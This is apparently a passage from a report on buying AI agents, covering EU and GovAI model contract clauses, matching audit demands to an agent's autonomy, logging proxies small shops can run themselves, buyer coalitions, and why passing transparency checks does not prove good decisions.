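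A buyer who uses template clauses still needs a lawyer. The European model clauses don't claim to be a full contract, and Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the official commentary for giving little help with fitting them into one. The GovAI Coalition likewise intends its standard clauses, which cover auditing among other topics, to complement an agency's existing contract language. Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can make negotiations drag on or fail, and that even the strictest contract won't prevent every problem.

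### Matching the demands to the stakes

A retailer that insisted on all ten criteria for every AI product would spend more on lawyers than it could lose to mistakes. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version of the clauses for high-risk AI and a lighter one that buyers can adapt for everything else. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that US states also scale their reviews to the risk, and that they make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. The renewal requirement matters because some of these contracts last a decade or more, and a fact sheet from the first year would describe a model that was no longer in use.

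One way to divide the ten criteria, again a synthesis, is by what the agent can do without a person:

| What the agent does | What the buyer should insist on | When to repeat the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies that a clerk reads and sends | Version identifiers, and labels on any reasoning text | After a complaint |
| Pays refunds of up to 5,000 euros | Version identifiers, notice, a full log, export, retention and audit rights | Every quarter, and after each new version |
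| Decides loan applications | All ten, although 7 and 8 apply only if the product shows reasoning | Every month, and before each new version goes live |

A company should keep its logs for as long as a mistake could still come to light. If customers have two years to dispute a refund, the retailer needs the log for at least two years.

A shop with three employees can't negotiate any of this with a large vendor, but it can refuse the standard product or sign for a month at a time instead of a year. It can also create some of the records itself if the product lets customers connect their own tools. The shop can put a small program between the agent and its order and payment systems. The program saves each request and reply on the shop's own disk and refuses any payment whose payee doesn't match the order. The shop can export these records and decide how long to keep them without the vendor's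 permission, but they won't show anything the agent does on the vendor's own servers.

If the product doesn't allow this, the shop can at least give the agent its own login, so the payment system records whether each refund came from the agent or a clerk. The shop can also keep a dated file for each test it runs. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* recommends recording the exact model identifier, prompts, tool settings, outputs and scoring method. The essay also recommends keeping old results when new ones arrive, because they can help show when a change happened.

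Small buyers have more influence when they act together. The GovAI Coalition began after vendors hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. City staff found that other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023. By March 2024 the coalition had more than 150 members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of whose authors worked for San José. A trade association of shops could send vendors a single questionnaire and share the answers with its members.

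### What passing does not prove

The ten criteria concern whether an outsider can find out what the agent did. An agent could approve every fraudulent claim it received and still meet all ten, as long as it recorded each approval accurately. To learn whether the agent makes good decisions, the retailer has to test it on cases with known outcomes.

A pass also applies only to the version, settings and kinds of task tested, and it can go out of date. For example, a pass earned after Copilot Studio's log was repaired would have gone out of date when the log became unreliable again. A vendor that knows about a trial could take more care with that account than with others, which is one reason to repeat the test after signing the contract.

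The retailer should state its conclusions narrowly, because none of these tests can support a claim as broad as "The agent is transparent." The retailer can defend a statement like "On 12 May, an outsider reconstructed 20 refunds from the exported log of harness 2.3," and a colleague who reads it a year later will know which version to compare.
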